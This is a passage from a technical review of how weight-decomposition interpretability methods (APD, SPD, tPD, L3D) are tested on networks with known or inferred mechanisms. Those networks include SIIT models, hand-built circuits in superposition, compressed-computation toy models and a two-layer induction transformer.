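| Unique extractor | the token, or a blank if it has appeared anywhere earlier |

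To combine tasks in one network, a token at the start of each input identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read that token. The combined causal model runs the causal models of all its tasks on every input and outputs the answer for the identified task.

In an interchange intervention between tasks, the base input might consist of parentheses while the source input contains the letter c, which the parentheses program can't process. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary. They could have limited interventions to pairs from the same task, but then nothing would have trained the head that reads the task token. Their solution may encourage the network to compute several tasks on every input and use the task token only to choose an answer. A decomposition should still give the unused circuits an importance of 0, since their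 results don't reach the output.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the training. In the original SIIT, a single combined update for the three losses had worked worse than separate updates. They suspected that the optimiser, Adam, was averaging over too many past gradients, so they lowered its β₂ setting from 0.999 to 0.9, and the combined update then converged. They reduced the weight of the behaviour loss from 1 to 0.4, so that matching the causal model under interventions counted for more. They also replaced random subsets of the unmapped parts, as in the later InterpBench models, to discourage backup behaviour.

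Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained and released the combined models but ran out of time to test whether any neurons had become polysemantic. Each circuit may use its own neurons inside the shared MLP, which would make the models much easier to decompose than intended. An experimenter could check this fairly easily by interchanging one neuron at a time and recording which tasks each one affects.

A correct decomposition of such a model should use subcomponents in the shared MLP and in the heads assigned to the current task, but none in heads that serve only other tasks. It may use the same MLP subcomponents for different tasks. For example, both parentheses tasks depend on the running difference between opening and closing parentheses, so one mechanism might serve both. If a decomposition gave an unexpected result, it would be hard to tell whether the method or the SIIT training caused it.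 Anders and Garriga-Alonso raise the same worry about sparse autoencoders, the tools for splitting activations that they had hoped to test. They had also reviewed the InterpBench tasks then available and judged that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation.

### Adding many small networks together

A hand-coded network avoids this uncertainty because its builder chooses every weight. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from Apollo Research, describes how to fit T small networks into a large one that has too few neurons to give each small network its own. If each small network has n weights and any input uses at most z of the networks, the large network needs roughly z·T·n weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its capacity therefore depends on its number of weights, whereas without superposition it would depend on its number of neurons.

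The weights of the large network are a sum, θ = θ₁ + … + θ_T, where the construction adds θ_t for circuit t. Each circuit therefore corresponds to a known vector in weight space, and a weight decomposition is supposed to find these vectors.

The original calculation of errors turned out to be wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors grow too quickly. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected the construction. Their version uses plain MLPs with D neurons per layer, and each small circuit has d neurons per layer. The large network holds S copies of every circuit neuron, on S different neurons. Two neurons of the same circuit never share a large neuron, and any two neurons of different circuits share at most one. From the second layer on, the weight matrix is

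W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

Here w_t is circuit t's own small weight matrix, U_t reads the circuit's values by averaging over their copies in the previous layer, and E_t writes the results to the copies in the next layer. (The first matrix is simply the identity, because the builder can place the inputs wherever they are needed.)

A tiny example shows both the known parts and the main difficulty. Take four large neurons and six circuits, each of which has one neuron and just copies its value (w_t = 1). With two copies per circuit, the six circuits can occupy the six possible pairs of neurons. Suppose they occupy the same pairs in both layers, and circuit A has neurons 1 and 2. Its share of W is then ½ in the four entries where rows 1 and 2 meet columns 1 and 2, and 0 elsewhere. The six shares add up to a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. If only A is active, with value 1,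 the neurons hold (1, 1, 0, 0) before the layer and (2, 2, 1, 1) after it:

| Circuit | Correct value | Value read before the layer | Value read after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The four that share one neuron with A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The one on neurons 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Half of A's value leaks into four inactive circuits. Their weights pass it on, and some of it returns to A and doubles A's value. This network has far too many circuits for its size to work, but the same leak is the leading source of error in large networks. The leak affects active circuits strongly only from the second layer on, so a single-layer test network would not reveal the problem.

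Linsefors and Bushnaq keep the leak small by making four assumptions:

- The number of active circuits, z, is much smaller than D/d.
- All neurons of an inactive circuit are at zero.
- A small disturbance to an inactive circuit disappears in the next layer, because the ReLU sets it to zero.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, so that returning noise partly cancels. In the example every weight is 1, so nothing cancels.

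Under these assumptions, the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is about √((l − 1)·z·T·d²/D²) relative to the signal, up to a constant factor. Keeping even the worst errors small limits T to roughly D²/(z²d²), again ignoring logarithms. For circuits with four neurons per layer, the formula gives these errors at the second layer:

| Large neurons per layer (D) | Circuits (T) | Active at once (z) | Typical error |
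|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 (no sharing needed) | 1 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 3 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 9% |

Doubling the width thus allows four times as many circuits at the same level of noise.

### Testing the construction with rotations

Linsefors and Bushnaq warned that their mathematics left out practical details, and they later tested it by hand-coding an MLP. Each of their circuits takes a two-dimensional vector and rotates it by a fixed angle at every layer when an on/off number is 1. They had first tried plain rotations, but the construction requires small disturbances to be turned into zero, which a rotation never does. The on/off number solves this because two of the circuit's four neurons apply a step function to it, which outputs 0 below 0.25 and 1 above 0.75.

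They fitted 557 circuits into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, using six copies of each circuit neuron. Without sharing, 250 would fit. They compared the errors with those from always guessing the average vector:

| Active circuits | Rotations (of five) for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

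The error theory worked well while the errors were small, for example in the first layer with one active circuit, but it predicted far too little noise deeper in the network. With one active circuit, the full formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but by then the network was no better than guessing, which corresponds to an error of 1. The calculation assumes that noise never switches on neurons used only by inactive circuits. When noise does switch them on, they let through more noise, which switches on still more neurons, a process Linsefors and Bushnaq call a "seizure".

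The theory was reliable only while T·d²/D² stayed below about 0.004. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, that limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing, so a network of this size cannot use superposition and stay within the reliable range. Staying within that range with ten times as many circuits as would fit without sharing requires 25,000 circuits and a layer width of 10,000. Decomposing one of that network's weight matrices could require about 75,000 rank-one pieces, containing 1.5 billion numbers in total.

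Extra layers that only clean up noise could allow deeper computations, although Linsefors and Bushnaq doubt that many more circuits would fit. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a construction with no error, but it requires exactly one circuit to be active on each input. A test built this way could not check whether a method handles several circuits active at once.

The rotation circuits also violated the assumption of uncorrelated weights, since they all contain the same on/off step. To stop the leaks from adding up, Linsefors and Bushnaq embedded the circuits' average weights separately and gave small negative weights to connections that a circuit doesn't use. Each circuit's own 4-by-4 matrix has rank three, so each large matrix after the first should contain 1,671 rank-one subcomponents for the circuits, which is above its maximum rank of 1,000. An input that uses one circuit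 should need only three of them per matrix. The correction for leaks complicates this decomposition because the matrix also contains the negative balancing weights.

One could treat the balancing weights as a separate component or divide them among the circuits' components. If they are separate, removing the inactive circuits would leave a correction for leaks that are no longer there, and removing the correction would let the leaks add up again. A method that tests random combinations might then mark many inactive circuits as needed. If the weights are divided, each circuit's leak and its correction disappear together, which better fits the idea of a removable mechanism. SPD and VPD may still have trouble finding this division, because they mask every rank-one piece separately.

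### Decompositions of networks with several circuits

No one appears to have published a weight decomposition of a multi-circuit SIIT model, the rotations network, or any other network built by the circuits-in-superposition method. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have not tested whether parameter decomposition separates a circuit's logic from interference in a network where the interference is known. The rotations network would allow this test, because one can calculate both the logic and the interference from its construction.

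An appendix to the APD paper describes the first of two related experiments. Braun and colleagues hand-coded a two-layer network that approximates four curves, each a combination of a sine and a cosine. Four control bits, each on 5% of the time, determine which curves the network adds together. Using only the components that APD selected, the network reproduced all four curves almost perfectly. However, each curve has its own ten neurons, so the circuits don't overlap and a person could read the correct split from the network's connections.

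Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on overlapping circuits, but in a trained network, with ten inputs, ten outputs and a narrower hidden layer. The network learned to multiply its input by a fixed random matrix A. Each input feature contributes to all the outputs, so the circuits for different features share weights. L3D found ten rank-one directions, each corresponding mainly to one input feature, and the coefficients derived from them closely matched those in A (r² = 0.92). This is encouraging, but only A is known for certain. The claim that each input feature has its own circuit is inferred from the sparse data.

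In a harder version, 30 input features came in six groups of five, and the features in each group were always on or off together. Chrisman and colleagues expected six circuits of rank five. They allowed L3D eight directions, and it used six, one for each group. But rank-one directions fitted the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so a good fit was weak evidence of the circuits' rank.

Networks trained to compute in superposition might provide another test, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2025) questions whether a well-known example computes in superposition.

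It is also unclear how much superposition a realistic test needs. Bushnaq has described very early results from decomposing GPT-2 Small, in which a layer rarely seemed to have more rank-one pieces than neurons. If that is right, the rotations network, with 1,671 pieces in layers of 1,000 neurons, is already more crowded than an ordinary language model. But those results come from weight decomposition itself, which could undercount the pieces if it failed to separate overlapping circuits.

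## Small trained networks whose mechanism was inferred from the task

Researchers have mostly tested weight decompositions on small networks with no implanted circuit. They train a network normally on an artificial task and infer from the task which mechanisms it should have learned. These networks have no attention layers, so they aren't transformers. But they have to fit more features into a layer than it has dimensions, or apparently compute more functions than it has neurons, a difficulty missing from the compiled and InterpBench models.

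| Network | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 40 in 10 | reproduce the input |
| The same with a hidden identity matrix | as above | reproduce the input |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 100 features, 50 neurons | output x + ReLU(x) for every feature |
| Compressed computation, two layers | 100 features, 25 neurons per layer | the same |
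| Compressed computation, three layers | 102 features, 17 neurons per layer | the same |

### Recovering features from superposition

The toy model of superposition computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and the expected decomposition has one rank-one part for each column of W. To compare a decomposition with this answer, Braun and colleagues looked for the component that best matches each column and averaged two numbers over the columns. One is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions agree. The other is the ratio of the lengths, which is 1 if the component has the right size. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same measures for SPD:

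| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The evidence that the methods separated the columns comes from plots of the components, in which each component has one large column. These two measures can't show this by themselves, because they compare only column j of a component with column j of W. A single APD component equal to the whole of W would score 1 on both.

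APD's components were about a tenth too short in the smaller network. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features contributed to this, and the pentagon described earlier shows how interference can cause problems. If the columns have length 1 and only feature 1 is on, the bias and the ReLU remove everything the other columns produce. Scaling those columns down in any combination leaves the output unchanged, so the expected decomposition passes SPD's test exactly.

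The one-column-per-feature answer works less well when features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours in the pentagon, both equal 1. Each lowers the other's output by 0.81, and both raise the output for feature 2. The network then outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and 0 for everything else. This output is wrong, but a decomposition still has to reproduce it, which requires column 2 even though feature 2 is off. Braun and colleagues think that APD's components learned small amounts of each other's columns to reproduce such noise. Inputs like this are rare when the features are sparse, so one column per feature remains a good approximation.

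APD also needed extensive tuning. The five-feature network was so brittle that Braun and colleagues had to compute the gradient scores on the decomposed model instead of the original, a change that didn't help in other networks. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, APD found the expected mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds. In the five-feature network, SPD reduced 15 of its 20 available subcomponents to almost nothing.

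The version with an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ tests whether a method splits a mechanism too finely. The identity matrix leaves the two-dimensional vector unchanged, so the expected answer is a single component made of two subcomponents. One might expect five, since five features pass through the matrix. Five pieces can indeed add up to it. If w₁ to w₅ are the columns of the pentagon, then

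I = 0.4 · (w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ + w₄w₄ᵀ + w₅w₅ᵀ)

But when only feature 1 is on, its own piece supplies just 40 per cent of the vector w₁, and the other four supply the rest. Every input therefore needs all five pieces, whereas splitting the matrix into two would require at most two pieces per input. SPD found two subcomponents in the small network and ten in the large one. Transcoders, by contrast, can keep dividing a linear map into finer features as they are given more features.

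### Functions that outnumber neurons

Braun and colleagues designed the compressed-computation model as a harder test. Each of its 100 inputs lies between −1 and 1 and is usually zero. A fixed random matrix W_E assigns each input a direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. An MLP with 50 neurons takes the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream, which the transpose of W_E then maps to 100 outputs. The target for each output is x + ReLU(x), where x is the corresponding input.

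The residual stream already carries x, so the MLP seems to need to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. A naive solution would use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50 functions, giving a squared error of about 0.083 per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features alike. Braun and colleagues therefore expected one mechanism per feature, each spread over several neurons.

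APD largely found this. Braun and colleagues gave it 130 components, because some always stopped responding to any input during training. They then removed half the components at a time. The output hardly changed when they kept the components an input was supposed to need, but the error rose sharply when they removed those components. However, some components also did part of the computation for a second feature, so removing them caused errors when that feature was active. The components were again too small. Braun and colleagues attribute much of this to the way APD selects a fixed number of components per batch, which sometimes activates more components than there are active features and spreads the computation among them.

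The two-layer version splits the 50 neurons between two MLPs, so a single function can depend on neurons in both. APD found components that span the layers, but more of them combined two features than in the one-layer version. Networks with more than two layers were hard to decompose with APD.

SPD separated the features more cleanly. It split the MLP's input matrix, W_in, into 100 subcomponents, one for each feature. Their weights closely matched the original, and none included part of a second feature. SPD did the same in the two- and three-layer networks, although the results there depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the neurons also contributed slightly too much in the decomposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

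APD and SPD decomposed the output matrix, W_out, differently. APD split it into about 100 parts, one per feature, and Braun and colleagues reported that APD had found the true mechanisms up to a small error. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that are all needed for nearly every input, so together they form one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, but after seeing SPD's they concluded that APD's was wrong because k had been badly chosen. They point out that SPD reconstructs the network more cleanly and that its result fits a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time.

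Those are good reasons to prefer SPD's answer, but the expected answer for W_out changed after a decomposition method produced a different one, so SPD's agreement with the new answer is not independent evidence that SPD works. SPD's result also depends on the strength of the minimality loss. If the loss is too strong, SPD splits W_out into roughly one piece per feature, as APD did. Reconstruction is then worse, so an experimenter has some reason to reject that setting without knowing the answer in advance.

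tPD, which decomposes only what chosen inputs use, had an easier job. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose inputs 5, 10 and 15 of the 100 as targets, and tPD found exactly three mechanisms in W_in, one for each. They did not switch on for other inputs. A full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponents per matrix, while tPD worked with as few as five. It also converged in about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500. This confirms that tPD can recover a chosen part of the full decomposition more cheaply, but it inherits any mistake in the full answer used for comparison.

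### The mixing term

In June 2025, Bhagat and colleagues argued in an online post that the compressed-computation model probably doesn't compute in superposition. Their argument begins with the residual stream, where inputs interfere slightly because their 100 random directions are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two such directions typically has a magnitude of around 0.03. If input 1 has value 1, the residual stream alone therefore produces about 0.03 or −0.03 at output 2, where the target is 0, and the MLP has to cancel it.

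The MLP's real task is therefore to approximate

ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_EᵀW_E

where the *mixing matrix* M adds a little of every input to every other output. Cancelling these errors looks like extra work for an MLP that already has too few neurons. A simplified example shows how it can nevertheless lower the loss.

Take two inputs and a network that can handle only one direction. Replace ReLU(x) with its linear part, x/2, and measure how much of the target matrix the network has to leave out:

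| Target matrix | Strength in its two directions | Total squared size | Smallest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ on the diagonal, no mixing | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ½ on the diagonal, 0.2 elsewhere | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

Mixing makes the target larger but also concentrates it in one direction. A network that covers this direction leaves out less of the target than it could without mixing. The trained network seems to do something similar. Bhagat and colleagues found that its 50 neurons read and write mostly within the 50 directions in which the target with mixing is strongest.

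To test the argument, they trained an MLP directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which reproduced the original results, and then varied M:

| Change | Effect on the loss for sparse inputs |
|---|---|
| Set M to zero | no better than the naive solution |
| Replace M with random numbers | better than naive, with the same pattern as the original |
| Replace M with symmetric random numbers | almost identical to the original |
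| Increase the size of the random numbers | falls until their standard deviation reaches about 0.03, then rises |
| Remove M after training and continue training | returns immediately to the naive level |

The network's advantage therefore depends on the mixing term. The last experiment rules out the possibility that mixing only helps training find a solution that would also work without it.

Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the trained network works. They built a network by hand from a factorisation of M, and it beat the naive solution, but it had a higher loss and less sparse weights than the trained network. They therefore say only that the trained network "probably" doesn't compute in superposition. The evidence against the original interpretation is much stronger than the evidence for any complete alternative.

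Braun and colleagues coined the term "compressed computation" because they suspected, but couldn't establish, that their network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. They had evaluated each network only at the sparsity of its own training data. When Bhagat and colleagues varied the sparsity of the test data separately, networks trained on sparse inputs did worse on dense ones, so the apparently weak dependence on sparsity was partly an effect of how Braun and colleagues had measured it.

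The SPD paper cites the post as a discussion of how the model may work, but still describes the task as computing more ReLU functions than the network has neurons. Bushnaq has since agreed that the finding makes the model a worse test than the developers had hoped. He still defends SPD's single component for W_out. He thinks a network that computes in superposition should combine many separate circuits in W_in but use W_out as a single linear map, because reading out every circuit separately would add a lot of noise.

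The criticism leaves SPD's split of W_in largely intact. An input with only feature i on passes through W_in along one direction, whatever the neurons do next, so one piece per feature is the natural split. A network with the naive solution would need only 50 pieces, so finding 100 shows that the network uses every feature, but not whether it uses them to compute 100 ReLU functions or to fit the mixing term.

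The comparison with the original weights couldn't have revealed the difference either. To measure what a neuron contributes to feature i, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly it reads input i by how strongly it writes to output i. Mixing affects the other outputs, which this measure ignores. APD and SPD could therefore match the expected answer almost perfectly even though that answer left out what mattered most, the effect of mixing.

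### Training with a different loss

The original loss, the mean squared error, only weakly rewards a network for handling every feature moderately well. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) replaced it with the mean fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. For example, if one network gets half of the features exactly right and misses the others by 1, a second network that misses every feature by some uniform amount has the lower squared error only if that amount is less than 0.71. Under the fourth power, it can miss by up to 0.84.

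They also removed the residual connection, so the target is exactly ReLU(x), with no mixing term to exploit. The network again has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and each input is on 2 per cent of the time. It learned only half the features when trained with squared error, but learned all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. The standard deviation of the errors across features fell from about 100 per cent of their mean to about 3 per cent. The naive solution's loss was about 28 times that of the network trained with the fourth power. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similar result.

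Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each feature has a *codeword*, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on. With 100 features and 50 neurons, every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's weights are about 0.34 for neurons in its codeword and −0.02 for the rest. If the feature is on with a positive value, the ReLU sets the neurons outside the codeword to zero. The output matrix then identifies the feature from the active neurons. This matrix is nearly a scaled version of the input matrix's *pseudoinverse*, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the input matrix.

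Two experiments support this description. In the first, the activations produced by one feature were placed on the neurons of another feature's codeword, and the largest output was always the second feature's. In the second, the network was rebuilt from the codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the output matrix. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's. The differences between individual weights inside the codewords remain partly unexplained, but this account is far more complete than any that has been given of the original model.

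The result lets us predict much of the correct decomposition. Splitting W_in by feature gives 100 pieces, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them. Splitting it by neuron gives 50 pieces, but the same input needs five to seven. SPD should therefore find the 100 per-feature pieces.

The decomposition of W_out is harder to predict. If W_out is split by neuron, a positive input again needs five to seven of the 50 pieces, because all the other neurons are at zero. If it is split by output, an input needs the piece for the correct output and the pieces for any other outputs with noticeable errors, since the decomposition has to reproduce those errors. Overlapping codewords make them common, so the split by neuron seems to need fewer pieces per input. That split differs from the rank-50 component that SPD found in the original model, where nearly every input needed all 50 pieces.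 Decomposing the new network would show whether SPD can distinguish the two cases.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to run APD and SPD on the network, but nobody appears to have published such a decomposition yet. They also trained a version with the original random embedding and found the same solution, so future tests can use features that don't line up with the coordinate axes.

A related experiment shows how easily one can infer the wrong mechanism from a task. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks to compute the logical AND of every pair of 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. This requires 4,950 outputs, and the main version had 1,000 neurons. In theoretical solutions, each neuron reads only a few inputs, but the trained network learned a dense solution in which every neuron reads every input, usually with a weight of about 0.1 or −0.25.

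For any given pair, one can sort the neurons by their two weights and combine the groups' outputs. Leaving out the noise from other inputs, and taking a bias of 0.05, a neuron outputs:

| Inputs on | A: both weights positive | B₁: only the first positive | B₂: only the second positive | C: both negative | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
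| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of the groups, so every neuron helps compute all 4,950 outputs. Newgas found the same kind of solution even with 4,950 neurons, enough for the network to use a separate neuron for each pair. An experimenter who relied on the theoretical solutions would have expected small, separate circuits and might have marked a correct decomposition of this network as a failure.

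### Which results hold up

The dispute affects the published results differently, depending on how well one can check the expected answer without running a decomposition.

| Result | Basis for the expected answer | Standing after the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| APD and SPD find the columns of W in the toy model of superposition | direct calculation with the trained weights | unaffected |
| SPD finds the hidden identity matrix | Bushnaq and colleagues inserted the matrix themselves | unaffected |
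| SPD finds 100 pieces in W_in, and tPD finds three of them | each feature enters W_in along its own direction | still correct about which weights a feature uses, but no longer evidence about computation in superposition |
| APD finds 100 parts in W_out | the apparent task | rejected by APD's own developers |
| SPD finds one rank-50 component in W_out | SPD's own result, supported by theory | plausible but not independently confirmed |
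| APD and SPD find mechanisms that span two or three layers | analogy with the one-layer model | weakened |

The multi-layer results are weaker because those networks use the same task and the same kind of random embedding, so the residual stream again gives the MLPs a mixing term to fit. Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the one-layer version, and additional layers may change the solution. APD and SPD may well have identified the right neurons in each layer, but whether these mechanisms compute ReLU functions in superposition is as uncertain as in the one-layer model.

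L3D's main result, described in the previous section, avoids this problem. Chrisman and colleagues chose the matrix that their network had to learn, so checking the coefficients that L3D recovered requires no assumptions about superposition.

SPD's advantages over APD also still hold, because they don't depend on what the compressed-computation model actually computes. SPD needed less tuning, its components were nearly the right size, and it succeeded with the identity matrix, where APD failed.

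The dispute also leaves open whether the assumption of parameter linearity holds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Olah and colleagues have questioned it. The successes with W and W_in can't resolve this, because a matrix that receives separate features always splits exactly into one piece per feature. The output matrix of the network trained with the fourth-power loss would be a better test, since the network's 50 neurons carry overlapping codewords for 100 features and researchers now know how most of it works.

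## A two-layer transformer trained on a task that needs induction

Among published decompositions, Christensen and Smith's comes closest to a test on a transformer with a known circuit. They applied their version of SPD to a small network that had learned *induction*, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that came after it. They did not implant a circuit, so the expected answer again comes from an argument about the task, but part of that argument is a proof.

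### Why the task takes two steps

In Christensen and Smith's task, each input has 64 tokens. Two are copies of a special token s, one at a random place and one at the end, and the rest are random. The network has to predict m, the token that follows the first s. For example, if the input were shortened to c, s, k, d, a, s, the answer would be k.

The network has two attention layers with one head each, a residual stream of 16 dimensions, and no MLPs or layer normalisation. Its vocabulary has 128 tokens. Training and the decomposition both used only the prediction at the last position.

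A single layer with one head can't solve this task. Suppose an input contains a and, later, b, with s just before one of them. The final score of a minus that of b is, up to a positive factor, a sum of one contribution from each position, and each contribution depends only on the position and the token there. Swapping a and b therefore changes the sum by the same amount wherever s is. But if s comes before the first place, the swap has to change the answer from a to b, so the sum must fall. If s comes before the second place, the swap has to change the answer from b to a, so the sum must rise, which is impossible if the change is the same in both cases.

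*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to solve the general version of the task, in which any token can be the repeated one.

With two layers there is a simple solution, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) constructs explicitly:

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The position of m now carries a mark meaning "s came before me".
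2. In the second layer, the last s attends to the position with that mark and copies the identity of its token, m.

The second-layer head is called an *induction head*, and the first is a *previous-token head*.

### Letting importance depend on other positions

In the version of SPD by Bushnaq and colleagues, the small MLP that predicts a subcomponent's causal importance receives activations from only one position, which is a problem for sequences. Christensen and Smith give the example of a sentence that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. When the network processes "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first, but an MLP that receives the same activations for both must give them the same importance. The problem is worst for value matrices, because a head can attend very differently to two positions with identical value vectors.

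They therefore put a minimal attention network, with one layer and one head, in front of the MLPs. For each position, it collects information from the other positions, using learned encodings of where they are. Each subcomponent's MLP receives this summary alongside the activations at its own position:

g_c(n) = σ( MLP_c( summary for position n, activations at position n ) )

Here g_c(n) is the importance of subcomponent c at position n, and σ is a function that keeps the result roughly between 0 and 1. The extra computation moderately slowed the decomposition of the induction network, from 12 training steps per second to 10 on sequences of 64 tokens, and from 9 to 6 on sequences of 1,024.

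The induction task requires this change because when m enters the first layer, its activations contain no information about the token before it. The old importance function could not have distinguished m from any other random token.

### The result for each matrix

Christensen and Smith gave SPD 100 subcomponents for each matrix. The table lists how many it used in total, and how many were active on average at each kind of position:

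| Matrix | Used in total | At the first s | At m | At the last s | At a random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| First layer, key | 1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.183 |
| First layer, value | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, query | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Second layer, key | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, value | 11 | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 |

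This is almost exactly the pattern expected from the two-step solution. In the first layer, m supplies the query and the first s supplies the key and value. In the second, the last s supplies the query and m supplies the key and value. The one exception is the first-layer key piece, which is also active at nearly a fifth of the random tokens. It may be needed there to keep some scores low, since removing a token's key sets its score to zero, which can be higher than its original score.

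The second value matrix needs more pieces because it has to carry the identity of m. Christensen and Smith believe that the last position can't distinguish 128 tokens if the information arrives along a single direction. That explains why there is more than one piece, but not why there are 11. In principle, two dimensions would be enough, with the 128 tokens at equal angles around a circle, although the scores of neighbouring tokens would then differ by only about 0.1 per cent. So the number 11 must reflect what this network happened to learn. About five of the 11 pieces are active for any m. There are 462 ways to choose five pieces from 11, so every token could have its own combination, but Christensen and Smith don't report whether it does.

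The other matrices need only one piece each, partly because s is always the same token. The first value matrix only has to pass on that s was there, and the second layer only has to find that signal. In ordinary text, any token may repeat, so the first layer would have to pass on which token came before, and the second would have to compare it with the current token. Those matrices would presumably need many pieces too, so this network is an easy case of induction.

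### Two checks on the pieces

To see whether a standard factorisation would do as well, Christensen and Smith split each matrix by singular value decomposition. They then removed one piece at a time, taking the smallest remaining piece from whichever matrix could lose it with the least damage to the output, until the damage reached a set limit. SPD matched the original output with fewer pieces. The trained matrices are therefore unlikely to have had very low rank, since any method would then have found few pieces. The comparison is a little unfair to singular value decomposition, which has to keep the same pieces at every position, while SPD can use different ones.

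The other check tests how m attends to the first s. The network uses Shortformer, which adds position information to the inputs of the query and key matrices but not to the value matrix's input or the residual stream. According to Christensen and Smith, the first key matrix aligns each token with the position after it. When they left the position information out of m's query, the share of m's attention that went to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.0941, even though the key at s kept its own position information. If positions can attend only to themselves and earlier ones, even attention would give s about 0.06 on average, so m hardly favours s without position information in its query. This is good evidence that the first layer relies on position, as a previous-token head should, but it doesn't show that the single query and key pieces capture how it does so.

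### The mismatch in the first layer

The weakest part of the result is the first layer's attention. Christensen and Smith compared the attention patterns of the original and decomposed networks using the KL divergence:

| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.0001 |
| Attention in the second layer | 0.002 |
| Attention in the first layer | 0.385 |

The subcomponents also add up to the original weights almost exactly, with a faithfulness loss of 3 × 10⁻⁹. But this only shows that the network matches the original when every subcomponent is fully on, while the attention figures show what happens when the supposedly unneeded ones are off.

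The outputs can match although the attention differs, because a head whose query is zero still spreads its attention evenly over the available positions. Christensen and Smith make this point themselves about their decomposition of GPT-2 small. For the short input from earlier, the share of first-layer attention that lands on the first s would be:

| Position and token | 1: c | 2: s | 3: k | 4: d | 5: a | 6: s |
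|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal previous-token head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head with a query only at m | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

These two heads behave differently at most positions, but both have their strongest effect on k, so the second layer can find k in either case.

If this accounts for the whole mismatch, it is fairly harmless, because the output doesn't depend on what the first layer does at those other positions. However, the mismatch is oddly small. If the original head attended sharply to the previous token everywhere and the decomposed head spread its attention evenly everywhere except at m, the divergence averaged over all 64 positions would be about 3, not 0.385. For this explanation to give 0.385, the original head would have to spread its attention widely at most positions and focus mainly when the previous token is s, which is a different mechanism from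 aligning every token with the next position.

The mismatch could also be at m itself, which would be more serious. Christensen and Smith don't state which positions their figure covers. If it covers only m, where the original gives the first s practically all the attention, a divergence of 0.385 means that the decomposed network gives it about 68 per cent. The mark would be weaker but perhaps still strong enough for the second layer. The decomposition would then have altered the step it was supposed to recover. Measuring the divergence separately at m and at the other positions would show where the mismatch is.

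The new importance function adds to the doubt because it can compute which token follows s, which is half of the task. When each mask equals the predicted importance, m is almost the only position with a first-layer query. The masks themselves then single out m, so a query piece that responded equally at every position would pass the test. Random masks protect against this by restoring the piece at other positions with varying strength. Christensen and Smith trained with random masks, but the reconstruction losses they report for the finished decomposition come from the weaker test, where masks are set exactly to the importances and all the unneeded parts disappear together.

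### What the task leaves open

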